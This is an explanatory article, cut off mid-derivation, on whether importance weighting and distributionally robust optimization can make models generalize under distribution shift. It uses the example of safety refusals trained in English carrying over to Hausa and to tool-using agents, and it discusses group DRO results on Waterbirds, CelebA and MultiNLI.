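# Can reweighting training data make AI systems behave well in new situations?

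## Distribution shift and the idea of reweighting training data

Machine-learning models learn their behavior from examples, and the situations they are used in often differ from those examples. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, describes a translation system trained mostly on news articles and then used to translate social media comments. This difference between training and use is called distribution shift. One classical response is reweighting, in which engineers keep the same examples and change only how much each one counts in training.

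The problem matters for AI safety because developers use a limited range of examples, most of them in English, to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse dangerous requests. People then use these models in many other languages and connect them to email, code and web browsers.

### Average loss and rare groups

Training needs a number for how wrong an answer is. This number is the loss: low for a good answer, high for a bad one. Ordinary training adjusts the model until its average loss over the training examples is as small as possible, a procedure with the name empirical risk minimization, or ERM. In symbols, it minimizes

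$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),\,y_i)$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_i$ one of the $n$ training inputs, $y_i$ the right answer to it and $\ell$ the loss. The average over the examples stands in for something nobody can compute, the expected loss over the whole distribution from which the examples came. A distribution here is an assignment of probabilities to every situation that could arise.

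A model can have a low average error and still fail completely on a small group. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, describe a task of telling cats from dogs in photos where 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. Suppose there are 1,000 such photos, half of each animal. A model that uses only the background labels 900 of them correctly. Its average error is 10%, but it mislabels all 50 outdoor cats and all 50 indoor dogs.

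Language data contain similar shortcuts. Michel recounts that crowd workers, asked to write sentences that contradict a given sentence, often just added "not" or "never". Models trained on these sentences learned to treat negation as a sign of contradiction, and failed on test sentences where it wasn't one.

### Changed proportions and new situations

Whether reweighting can help depends on how the new situations relate to the old ones, and in particular on the support of each distribution. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines the support of a distribution as the set of cases where its probability density is above zero. Informally, this is everything that could turn up, however rarely.

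*Change is Hard* (2023) describes subpopulation shift as a change in the proportions of some subpopulations between training and deployment. If the training data are a mixture of $K$ groups with shares $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$, the test data contain the same groups with different shares $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_K$. In the cat and dog photos, a severe shift would put 90% of the cats outdoors and 90% of the dogs indoors. The background model's error would then rise from 10% to 90%, even though every combination of animal and setting appeared in training.

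An out-of-support shift introduces situations that had zero probability in training. For example, a model trained only on daytime photos and then used at night has no training examples of night-time lighting.

Real shifts are seldom so clear-cut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues base their definition on what one could "reasonably" sample from the training distribution, and they note that purely in-support shifts are hard to find in nature. When they used a collection of sketches to test models trained on photos, they had to train a separate classifier to estimate which sketches could pass for training images.

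Support also applies to whole situations rather than to their individual elements. If a dataset contains only indoor cats and outdoor dogs, an outdoor cat is outside its support, even though cats and outdoor backgrounds both appear in the data. This is easy to miss with photos and becomes important with language models.

### Importance weighting

Suppose the engineers know how the proportions will change. They can then make the training data imitate the future by multiplying the loss on each example by a weight, the density of that example under the test distribution divided by its density under the training distribution:

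$$w(x,y)=\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}$$

In the example of the reversed photos, outdoor cats go from 5% of the training set to 45% of the test set, so each gets a weight of 9, as does each indoor dog. Indoor cats and outdoor dogs go from 45% to 5%, so each gets a weight of one ninth. With these weights, the background model's 100 mistakes count as 900 out of a total of 1,000. Its weighted training error is 90%, the same error it would make after the shift, so minimizing the weighted average no longer favors the shortcut.

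*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the method to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. Shimodaira studied covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to any given input stays the same, so the ratio depends only on the input densities. Fang and colleagues use the more general version above and prove that the weighted training loss equals the test loss whenever the training support covers the test support. Where it does not, the equality fails because some test cases have no corresponding training examples to reweight.

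Large weights make the result less stable even in the favorable case. In the photo example, 100 pictures now carry 90% of the total weight, so their accidental features strongly influence the model. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a common compromise, which raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half turns 9 into 3 and one ninth into one third, so the 100 pictures carry half the total. This corrects the shift less completely but makes the result more stable. The best power depends on things engineers do not know beforehand, such as how severe the shift is and how noisy the data are.

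### Distributionally robust optimization

Usually nobody knows the future proportions. Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, replaces the single forecast with a set of distributions that might come about, the uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$, and trains the model to do as well as it can on the worst of them:

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

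The expression after "max" is the expected loss when situations come from the distribution $q$.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how many papers a newsvendor should stock when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Scarf worked out which demand distribution with that mean and variance would cost the vendor most. He then chose the order that minimized this worst-case cost, as *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (2024) recounts. Operations researchers developed the approach for decades, with applications such as option pricing. From about 2013, some of them began to define the uncertainty set as a neighborhood around the observed data, with a radius to be chosen. At radius zero, the set contains only the observed data, and DRO reduces to ERM.

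The method depends heavily on the choice of set. Michel states two competing requirements. The set must cover the test distributions one cares about, and it must not be so pessimistic that no model could do well on all of it. If the training examples have group labels, a natural choice is the set of all mixtures of those groups, which gives group DRO. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its groups, so no mixture can have a higher loss than the worst group alone. The training objective is therefore the highest group loss.

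ERM and group DRO choose differently between the background model and a second model that errs on 20% of each of the four groups of photos. ERM selects the background model because its average error is 10%, against 20% for the second model. Group DRO selects the second model because the background model's error on its worst group is 100%. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, in practice, the group DRO algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it at each step, by more when that group's current loss is higher, so training keeps shifting toward the groups on which the model does worst.

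Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), as Zhai and colleagues define it, is a kind of reweighting. They require every distribution in the uncertainty set to give zero probability to anything that has zero probability under the training distribution. On a finite dataset, each distribution in the set is therefore a list of weights on the existing examples. Some other versions of DRO drop this condition and let the data points themselves change.

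### How a language model learns to refuse

Language models are trained in several stages on very different data. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to prompts. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that score well. The score may come from a second model trained on human judgments or, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes, from a fixed rule that checks the answer.

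Developers add refusals mainly in the later rounds of training. They mix harmful prompts, each paired with a polite refusal for the model to imitate, into a much larger set of ordinary requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier findings that making these examples about 5% of the data is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

Few developers publish their training data in full, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists what went into its Olmo 3 models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the chat version, safety prompts made up about 5% of the prompts in supervised fine-tuning (110,295 of 2,152,112) and about 10% of those in preference training (26,671 of 259,922). Even if each safety prompt in fine-tuning were a thousand tokens long, together they would equal roughly 0.002% of the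 pretraining text.

The same fine-tuning mix has 227,579 examples of tool use, twice as many as for safety. A tool call is a request, written by the model in a fixed format, for outside software to do something, such as run a search, fetch a web page or send a message. The software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. An agent is a system in which a model makes such calls over several steps, reading each result before deciding on the next, until the task is done. In these settings, called agentic contexts, a model's mistakes can be actions as well as bad text.

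### One harmful request, three settings

Suppose developers have trained an assistant to refuse harmful requests in English chat, and it declines when someone asks in English for help with a fraud. Later, someone makes the same request in Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria, Niger and Ghana. Later still, someone makes it when the assistant has access to a browser and an email account and could carry out the fraud itself.

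Both changes have counterparts in current practice. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how safely other models handled requests in ten African languages, including Hausa, and in English translation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 76.0 out of 100 in English and 32.2 in the African languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 and 96.7, so the gap is large for some models and small for others.

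Counting refusals would not have shown this reliably. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave 500 harmful Hausa prompts to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from China, and counted a refusal every time. But 96% of the refusals were of low linguistic quality, and the model had often failed to engage with the Hausa. Success in the running example therefore means that the assistant understands the request and declines it.

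The experiments in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) include a small refusal training set of 80 harmful requests with short refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples contains a tool definition, tool call or tool output.

Which kind of shift the assistant faces depends on its training data. If the developers included even a few harmful requests in Hausa, with refusals, then the Hausa request belongs to a rare group, and larger weights can make that group count for more. If they included none, the request lies outside the support of the safety data. This can happen even when a model trains on harmless requests in Hausa, harmless tool use and harmful requests in English, because none of those examples has to combine a harmful request with Hausa or tool use. Olmo 3's fine-tuning mix, for example, draws about 100,000 prompts from Aya, a multilingual collection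 with a Hausa portion, and lists them, like the tool-use examples, separately from the safety prompts.

Giving more weight to the Hausa examples would then train the model to answer ordinary Hausa requests better, and giving more weight to the refusals would train it to refuse more reliably in English. How it responds to a Hausa request that it should refuse depends on how it generalizes, including whether it has learned the goal its developers intended or one that only looked the same in English chat. The question is how much reweighting can change the way the model generalizes.

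## Why reweighting cannot test a model on situations missing from the data

If the assistant's training data contain no harmful requests in Hausa, no importance weight can make such requests count in training. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) usually has the same limit. It doesn't require anyone to choose the weights in advance, but it can only find distributions in its uncertainty set, and the usual sets exclude every distribution that contains new situations.

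### What the usual uncertainty sets contain

Zhai and colleagues' definition of DRO allows only distributions that give zero probability to anything outside the training support. This condition is called absolute continuity and is written $Q \ll P$, where $Q$ is an allowed distribution and $P$ is the training distribution. The density ratio $dQ/dP$ then exists and serves as an importance weight.

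Many uncertainty sets consist of all distributions within some distance, the radius, of the training distribution. A common family of distances, the f-divergences, takes the average of a function of the density ratio:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right]$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, so identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Choosing $f(t)=t\ln t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats, and $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) defines chi-squared with an extra factor of one half, which would halve the chi-squared figures below.

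If an event has probability $p$ in training and a distribution $Q$ raises it to $q$ by scaling up everything in the event equally, the density ratio there is $t=q/p$, and the event adds $p\,f(t) = q\,f(t)/t$ to the divergence. As $p$ shrinks toward zero with $q$ fixed, $t$ goes to infinity, and for both KL and chi-squared, so does $f(t)/t$. Kuhn and colleagues explain that any $f$ that grows faster than linearly in this way makes the divergence infinite unless $Q \ll P$. So no finite radius allows a distribution that gives positive probability to an event missing from the training data.

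Conditional value at risk (CVaR) has the same limit. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Minimizing it is equivalent to DRO over all distributions $Q \ll P$ whose density ratio to $P$ is at most $1/\alpha$. An event with training probability $p$ has probability at most $p/\alpha$ under any such $Q$, so an event with zero training probability still has probability zero.

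The exact cost of raising an event from $p$ to $q$ is easy to compute. The cheapest way is to scale everything inside the event by one factor and everything outside it by another, which gives

$$\chi^2=\frac{(q-p)^2}{p(1-p)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The table shows what each kind of set requires to include a distribution in which half of all cases come from one context, such as harmful requests in Hausa.

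| Share of the context in training | Chi-squared radius | KL radius (nats) | CVaR level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 1.61 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 249 | 2.76 | 0.2% |
| One in a million | 250,000 | 6.21 | 0.0002% |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | none |

Although the values in the KL column grow slowly, a slightly larger radius would only reach rarer events, not the last row. A radius large enough to raise one particular 0.1% of the data to half of the total also allows this for any other 0.1%, including examples with wrong labels. Training then guards against future data made up largely of labeling mistakes, which is the kind of excessive pessimism that Michel warns about.

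Group DRO avoids some of that pessimism because its set contains only mixtures of named groups. If group $g$ has distribution $P_g$ and the mixture gives it a share $\lambda_g$, the probability of an event $A$ is

$$Q(A)=\sum_g \lambda_g P_g(A)\;\le\;\max_g P_g(A)$$

Reweighting groups can never make an event more common than it already is in the group where it is most common. Suppose the developers divide their data into harmful and harmless requests, and 2% of the harmful ones are in Hausa. Even if Group DRO puts all its weight on harmful requests, only 2% of the weighted data will be in Hausa. Making harmful Hausa requests a separate group would remove this limit, but only if the data contains some, because an empty group has no loss to compute.

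Some f-divergences allow new situations. Kuhn and colleagues point out that for total variation, where $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$ grows only linearly, the divergence stays finite when $Q$ contains situations that $P$ does not. A total variation set of radius 0.1 includes distributions that place 10% of their probability on situations absent from training. The KL divergence with its arguments reversed also stays finite, and it puts a distribution with half its probability on new situations only $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, away.

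This is of limited help, because the set doesn't describe the new situations or the right response to them. In its worst case, the "right" answer to a fraud request in Hausa can just as easily be helpful instructions as a refusal, so training against that case gives no reason to prefer refusing. Kuhn and colleagues note that much of the DRO literature explicitly requires $Q \ll P$. With this restriction, finding the worst case on a finite dataset becomes a manageable calculation over weights on the existing examples. To cover new situations, engineers have to specify where those situations come from, as they do with Wasserstein sets, which move the data points themselves.

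### Models with the same loss under every weighting

Compare two assistants that respond identically to everything in the training support. On a harmful request in Hausa, which lies outside it, assistant $f_1$ refuses and assistant $f_2$ complies. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(f_1)]=\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(f_2)]\quad\text{for every } Q \ll P$$

because the only cases on which they differ have zero probability under every such $Q$. ERM, importance weighting, group DRO and the f-divergence sets with the restriction all give the two assistants the same score. Which one the developers end up with depends on other things, such as what the model learned in pretraining or the course that training happens to take.

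Fang and colleagues work out what this means for the loss that engineers see. They distinguish four cases: the training and test supports coincide, the training support is wider, the test support is wider, or the two overlap only in part. Whenever the training support fails to cover the test support, they prove, the weighted training loss is lower than the true test loss for every model. The proof splits the test loss $R(f)$ into two regions, where $S_{\text{tr}}$ and $S_{\text{te}}$ are the training and test supports:

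$$R(f)=\int_{S_{\text{te}}\cap S_{\text{tr}}}\!\!\ell\;p_{\text{te}}\;+\;\int_{S_{\text{te}}\setminus S_{\text{tr}}}\!\!\ell\;p_{\text{te}}$$

The weighted training loss equals the first integral and omits the second, which covers the missing region. The second integral is positive because that region has positive probability in use and because cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is always above zero. The weighted loss therefore underestimates the model's loss in use, making the model look better than it is.

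An overly optimistic loss does not always produce a bad model, as a small experiment by Fang and colleagues illustrates. They draw points from four squares in a two-by-two grid but train only on points from the left two squares, where the top points are red and the bottom points are blue. In one version, the right side has the same pattern, so a model that extends the left side's boundary in a straight line classifies every point correctly. In the other version, the colors on the right are swapped, so the same line gets every point on the right wrong and overall accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

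In both versions, the correct importance weight is one half for every training point, so training is identical. Success depends entirely on whether the right side happens to continue the pattern of the left. An assistant trained to refuse only in English is in the same position when someone writes to it in Hausa.

### Adding examples from the missing region

Fang and colleagues propose a repair, generalized importance weighting, that starts from a small labeled validation set with the same distribution as the test data. A classifier first sorts the validation examples into those that resemble the training data and those that do not. The familiar examples serve to estimate weights for the training set. The unfamiliar ones go directly into training. If $\alpha$ now stands for the share of test cases inside the training support, the objective is

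$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{tr}}}[w\,\ell]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{new}}}[\ell]$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the distribution of test cases outside the training support, and $w$ is the density of the test cases inside it divided by the training density. Together the two terms equal the true test loss, whichever of the four cases applies.

The experiments deliberately leave some kinds of images out of the training data. The fifth column shows a simpler way to use the same validation images, which is to train on the original data first and then on the validation set alone.

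| Task | In training | In testing | Ordinary weighting | Training, then validation set | Generalized weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit | digits 0–3 | digits 0–9 | 80.5% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| Odd or even digit | digits 0–3 | digits 2–9 | 75.1% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
| Which digit | red digits | red, green and blue digits | 39.5% | 80.4% | 93.9% |
| Which of 20 categories | 2 of 5 subclasses each | all 5 subclasses | 55.8% | 42.8% | 59.7% |

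The colored digits give the clearest result. A model that read every red digit correctly and guessed at the green and blue ones would score about 40%, almost exactly what ordinary weighting achieved. Fang and colleagues examined the learned filters and found that the ordinary methods relied mainly on the red color channel, while generalized weighting used all three. A variant of importance weighting whose weights stay finite outside the training support scored only 39.3%, so the low score was due to the lack of green and blue examples, not the undefined weights by themselves.

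On this task the simpler procedure reaches 80.4%, so most of the improvement comes from having the new examples at all. On the 20 categories, generalized weighting gains only about four points over ordinary weighting. A competing method that also trains on the validation images, and makes the internal representations of same-category images more similar, does slightly better at 60.9%.

In another test, Fang and colleagues kept the images the same and changed only how training used them. They treated some of the unfamiliar validation images as familiar, so that these images influenced the weights on the training data but did not train the model directly. On the odd-or-even task, with a fifth of the training labels scrambled, accuracy fell from 94.6% when no unfamiliar images were treated this way to 86.8% when 70% were.

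The repair requires a validation set that follows the test distribution exactly and is not too small. For the assistant, this means collecting harmful requests in Hausa with suitable refusals and training on them, which goes beyond reweighting.

### Situations that are barely in the data

Engineers reweight a finite sample from a distribution, and that sample can miss requests that are within the distribution's support. If the process that produced the 110,295 safety prompts in Olmo 3's fine-tuning mix generated some kind of request once in a million times, the chance that those prompts include no example of it is about 90%. Without an example, engineers cannot give that kind of request more weight, even though it is within the support.

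*Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) describes a more general version of the problem. If the true distribution is continuous, as with measurements that never repeat exactly, an f-divergence set around a finite sample does not contain the distribution the sample came from, unless it contains every distribution. Guarantees for new examples therefore require something else, typically assumptions about how complex the possible loss functions are, which ERM also needs. Robustness to reweighting alone does not ensure that a model generalizes, even to new examples of familiar kinds.

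When a rare situation does have a few examples, the question becomes how much those few can carry. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) expresses effective sample size as a fraction of the dataset. When the fraction is one half, a weighted average is about as reliable as an unweighted average over half as many examples. The paper also connects this measure to a bound on how well a model generalizes under covariate shift.

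Suppose ten examples in a million carry half of the total weight. Each of the ten has 5% of the weight, so their squared shares sum to $10\times 0.05^2=0.025$. The other 999,990 examples add almost nothing to this sum, so the effective sample size is about $1/0.025=40$. Ten more examples of the rare situation would double it, while another million examples without the situation would barely change it. For exact importance weights, the effective sample size is about $n/(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, because on average over samples $\sum_i w_i^2/n = 1+\chi^2$ and $\sum_i w_i/n=1$. If reweighting a million examples raises a context's share of the weight from 0.1% to 50%, the effective sample size is about 4,000.

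Large weights become hard to avoid when each example has many features. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) study this problem in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Their setting is causal inference, where researchers compare people who received a treatment with people who did not, but the same mathematics applies to training and test data. If the two sets are mixed in equal numbers, strict overlap means that every example, given its features, has a probability of at least some fixed $\eta>0$ of coming from each set. This keeps the density ratio between $\eta/(1-\eta)$ and $(1-\eta)/\eta$. In the photo example of the previous section, the weights ran from one ninth to 9, which corresponds to $\eta=0.1$.

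A bound on the ratio for each example also bounds the distance between the two distributions as a whole. D'Amour and colleagues show that, with equal numbers in the two sets,

$$\mathrm{KL}\le(1-2\eta)\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta},\qquad \chi^2\le\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4$$

For $\eta=0.1$ the limits are 1.76 nats and 7.1, and the reversal of the cat and dog photos reaches both exactly. The limits do not depend on the number of features, but KL divergence adds up over features. Each feature adds whatever information it gives about the example's source beyond what the earlier features gave. So the more features there are, the less each can differ on average between training and test. For independent features with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference between training and test means can be at most about $2.67/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features, which is 0.27 for 100 features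 and 0.027 for 10,000.

Many small differences can together have just as strong an effect. For example, 100 independent yes-or-no features might each be "yes" in 50% of training cases and 60% of test cases. Every combination has positive probability in both, so the supports are identical. Yet the largest density ratio is $1.2^{100}$, more than 80 million, and the effective sample size is about a fiftieth of the real one. With 1,000 such features, the effective sample size is the real one divided by about $10^{17}$, and a few examples would carry most of the weight in any dataset that anyone could collect.

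Real features are rarely independent, and D'Amour and colleagues identify conditions under which their result is less restrictive. If a few underlying factors drive most of the variation, the limit on mean differences need not shrink. Text has strongly correlated features, so the calculation for independent features overstates the problem there. If the shift depends on only a few features, overlap in those features is enough, so reweighting remains practical for the photos, where animal and setting account for the whole change.

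They also show that under strict overlap, no classifier can tell the two sets apart with accuracy above $1-\eta$, whatever the correlations. A simple program can often recognize a tool call from its format. If it separates tool use from ordinary chat with 99.9% accuracy, $\eta$ is at most 0.1%, and some density ratios must be at least 999 or at most $1/999$. Statisticians often respond to poor overlap by trimming, which means discarding the examples that lack overlap. Here, keeping only examples with at least a 10% probability of belonging to each set would retain at most 1% of the combined data.

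### Pretraining and internal representations

Fang and colleagues define support over pairs of an input and its right answer, so a situation can be outside the support even when the training data cover its topic. A language model's pretraining text may contain nearly everything, including Hausa, fraud and records of software at work, but what matters for safety is whether the data pair a harmful request with the right behavior. A Hausa web page about fraud gives the model an example of how such pages continue. Raising its weight makes the model better at predicting similar pages but gives it no example of an assistant declining to help.

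The objection is right that pretraining affects how a model handles new situations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input feature by a learned number and adds up the results. They assume that the fine-tuning inputs vary in only some of the possible directions, like photos that never vary in lighting because all of them show daytime. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then ends at

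$$\hat w = w^{*}_{\text{ref}}+\mathrm{proj}_{\perp}\,w_{\text{init}}$$

The fine-tuning data determine the first term, which governs behavior in the directions that the data cover. The second term is the part of the starting point $w_{\text{init}}$ that lies in the remaining directions, and fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. Pretraining can improve this term by supplying a better starting point, but reweighting cannot, because each fine-tuning step is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and no choice of weights produces a step in a direction that those inputs don't cover.

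Their experiments with image classifiers fit this account. They compared 55 pretrained models with 78 trained from scratch, all on the same photo collection, and measured how far the pretrained ones exceeded the accuracy predicted from their performance on ordinary photos. Some pretrained models did much better than predicted on sketches, but none beat the prediction by more than 1.8 percentage points on a new set of photos that closely resembles the original. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a pretrained model to recognize blond hair using only pictures of women, and it carried the skill over to men better than models trained from scratch did.

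A model can therefore behave well in situations its fine-tuning data doesn't cover, and training it to refuse requests in English may similarly lead it to refuse them in Hausa. That would be due to pretraining, and the evidence from image classifiers doesn't show how far refusals carry over.

Reweighting only corrects changed proportions, even if support is judged by the model's internal representation (the list of numbers it computes from a text) and not by the text itself. A Hausa request and its English translation might produce almost the same numbers, which would put the Hausa request inside the support and make its weights well defined. But if the two representations are identical, the rest of the model treats the requests identically, so ERM on the English examples gets this benefit without reweighting. Weights add something only if the shared region of the representation is rare in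 the training data.

The representation also depends on what the model has learned so far. The ordinary weighting method that Fang and colleagues tested computes its weights from the model's loss values during training. This did not help with the green and blue digits, because training on red digits does little to train filters for the other color channels.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) investigates a further risk of computing weights from representations, which is that the representations may leave out something that differs between training and use. The text may lack the information, such as its author's identity, or the model may fail to encode it. The weights then correct only for the part of the shift that the representations capture. Statisticians call the resulting error omitted variable bias, the distortion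 caused by leaving a relevant factor out of an analysis.

Lin and colleagues used GPT-4.1's results on high school competition mathematics problems to predict how well the OpenAI model would do on two sets of altered versions. One set changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the logic needed for the solution. They used a doubly robust estimate, which combines importance weights with a model that predicts the loss, so the estimate can still be accurate if only one of the two is wrong. The estimates were too optimistic for both sets, and more so for the set with changed logic.

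The size of the weights helps to explain this. Lin and colleagues compute $\nu^2$, the average squared density ratio between the representations of the altered and the original problems. It equals 1 if the two sets of representations have the same distribution. When the representations came from several older and smaller language models, $\nu^2$ was close to 1 even for the problems with different logic. The weights would then change almost nothing, even though the different logic matters a great deal for solving the problems. With GPT-4.1's own representations, $\nu^2$ was much larger. Stronger models may thus reveal more of a shift, but with larger weights and a smaller effective sample size.

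To allow for what the weights miss, Lin and colleagues add a safety margin to the estimated loss:

$$\text{worst-case loss}=\text{estimated loss}+\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how poorly the representation predicts the loss. $C_Y$ measures how much the omitted variables would improve that prediction, $C_D$ measures how much they would improve the prediction of the density ratio, and $\rho$ measures how closely the two improvements are correlated. Engineers can estimate $\sigma$ and $\nu$ from data, but they have to assume values for $C_Y$, $C_D$ and $\rho$.

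In experiments on rating the emotional tone of sentences and on detecting hate speech, training against this worst case improved performance on the new data compared with ordinary doubly robust training, but performance declined when the assumed margin grew too large. The best value for the product of $\rho$, $C_Y$ and $C_D$ was about 0.8 in the first task and 0.06 in the second, so a margin that suits one shift can be far too large for another.

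The derivation also assumes overlap, which means that any text that can occur in use must have had a positive probability in training. The margin can account for a change in proportions that the representation does not capture, but it gives no bound for a kind of request that had zero probability in training.

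## What reweighting achieves for rare cases that are in the data

When a few harmful requests in Hausa get extra weight in training, how much this helps with new ones depends on what the model learns from those few examples. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, which sort images or sentences into categories, and much of it concerns group DRO.

### How group DRO updates its weights

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed the training algorithm that later comparisons of group DRO use. It alternates between two updates. One changes the weight $q_g$ of each group, using the group's current average loss $L_g$ and a step size $\eta$:

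$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

The other moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and the step size is 1. The algorithm multiplies the weights by $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$ and $e^{1}\approx2.72$, then rescales them to sum to one, which gives about 0.31 and 0.69. The second group's loss now counts 2.2 times as much as the first's in the parameter update. If the losses stayed the same, the next round would give 0.17 and 0.83. Once the second group's loss falls below the first's, the weights begin to move back.

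Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the highest loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. The gradual version adds less than 5% to the training time. They prove that for convex losses, which have no local minima apart from the lowest point, the worst-group loss approaches its best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are non-convex, so the evidence for them is experimental.

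### Results on three datasets

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with a misleading shortcut. In Waterbirds, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, it has to recognize blond hair in photos of celebrities, and 1,387 of 162,770 images show blond men. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the rarest group, with 1,521 of 206,175 examples, the sentence follows even though it contains a negation.

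The table gives accuracy on test data in percent, first on average and then for the worst group.

| Dataset | Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
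| CelebA | strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With standard training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. These networks have enough parameters to fit every training example, and they reached at least 99% accuracy on the worst group's training data with or without group DRO, so group DRO had almost no loss left to shift weight toward. Almost all the errors appear on new examples, because the model has fitted the rare training examples without learning a rule that carries over to others like them.

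The runs in the other rows keep the model from fitting every training example, either with a strong penalty on large parameter values (a coefficient 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one) or with early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The model then gets some training examples wrong, and the training objective determines which ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, against 97.5% for group DRO. The penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where early stopping was necessary.

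Even then, models generalize less well on small groups. In the penalized Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C=2$, this adds about 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for one of 3,500, so training puts more weight on the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

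Fixed weights are simpler than group DRO and sometimes do nearly as well. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned every method, weighting each group by the inverse of its size gave worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. But on MultiNLI, fixed weights reached only 64.8%, below both ERM (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always leads to the group DRO solution, but they give a counterexample showing that such weights may not exist for non-convex losses.

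### Why weights stop mattering at zero training error

Zhai and colleagues explain the failure of standard training with a theorem about every method that repeatedly reweights a fixed set of examples. It covers fixed importance weights, group DRO and most other versions of DRO. They start with a linear model, which uses the same kind of sum as logistic regression, and with the squared error as the loss. Each training step changes the parameters $\theta$ by

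$$\theta^{(t+1)}-\theta^{(t)}=-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^{(t)}\,x_i\,\big(f^{(t)}(x_i)-y_i\big)$$

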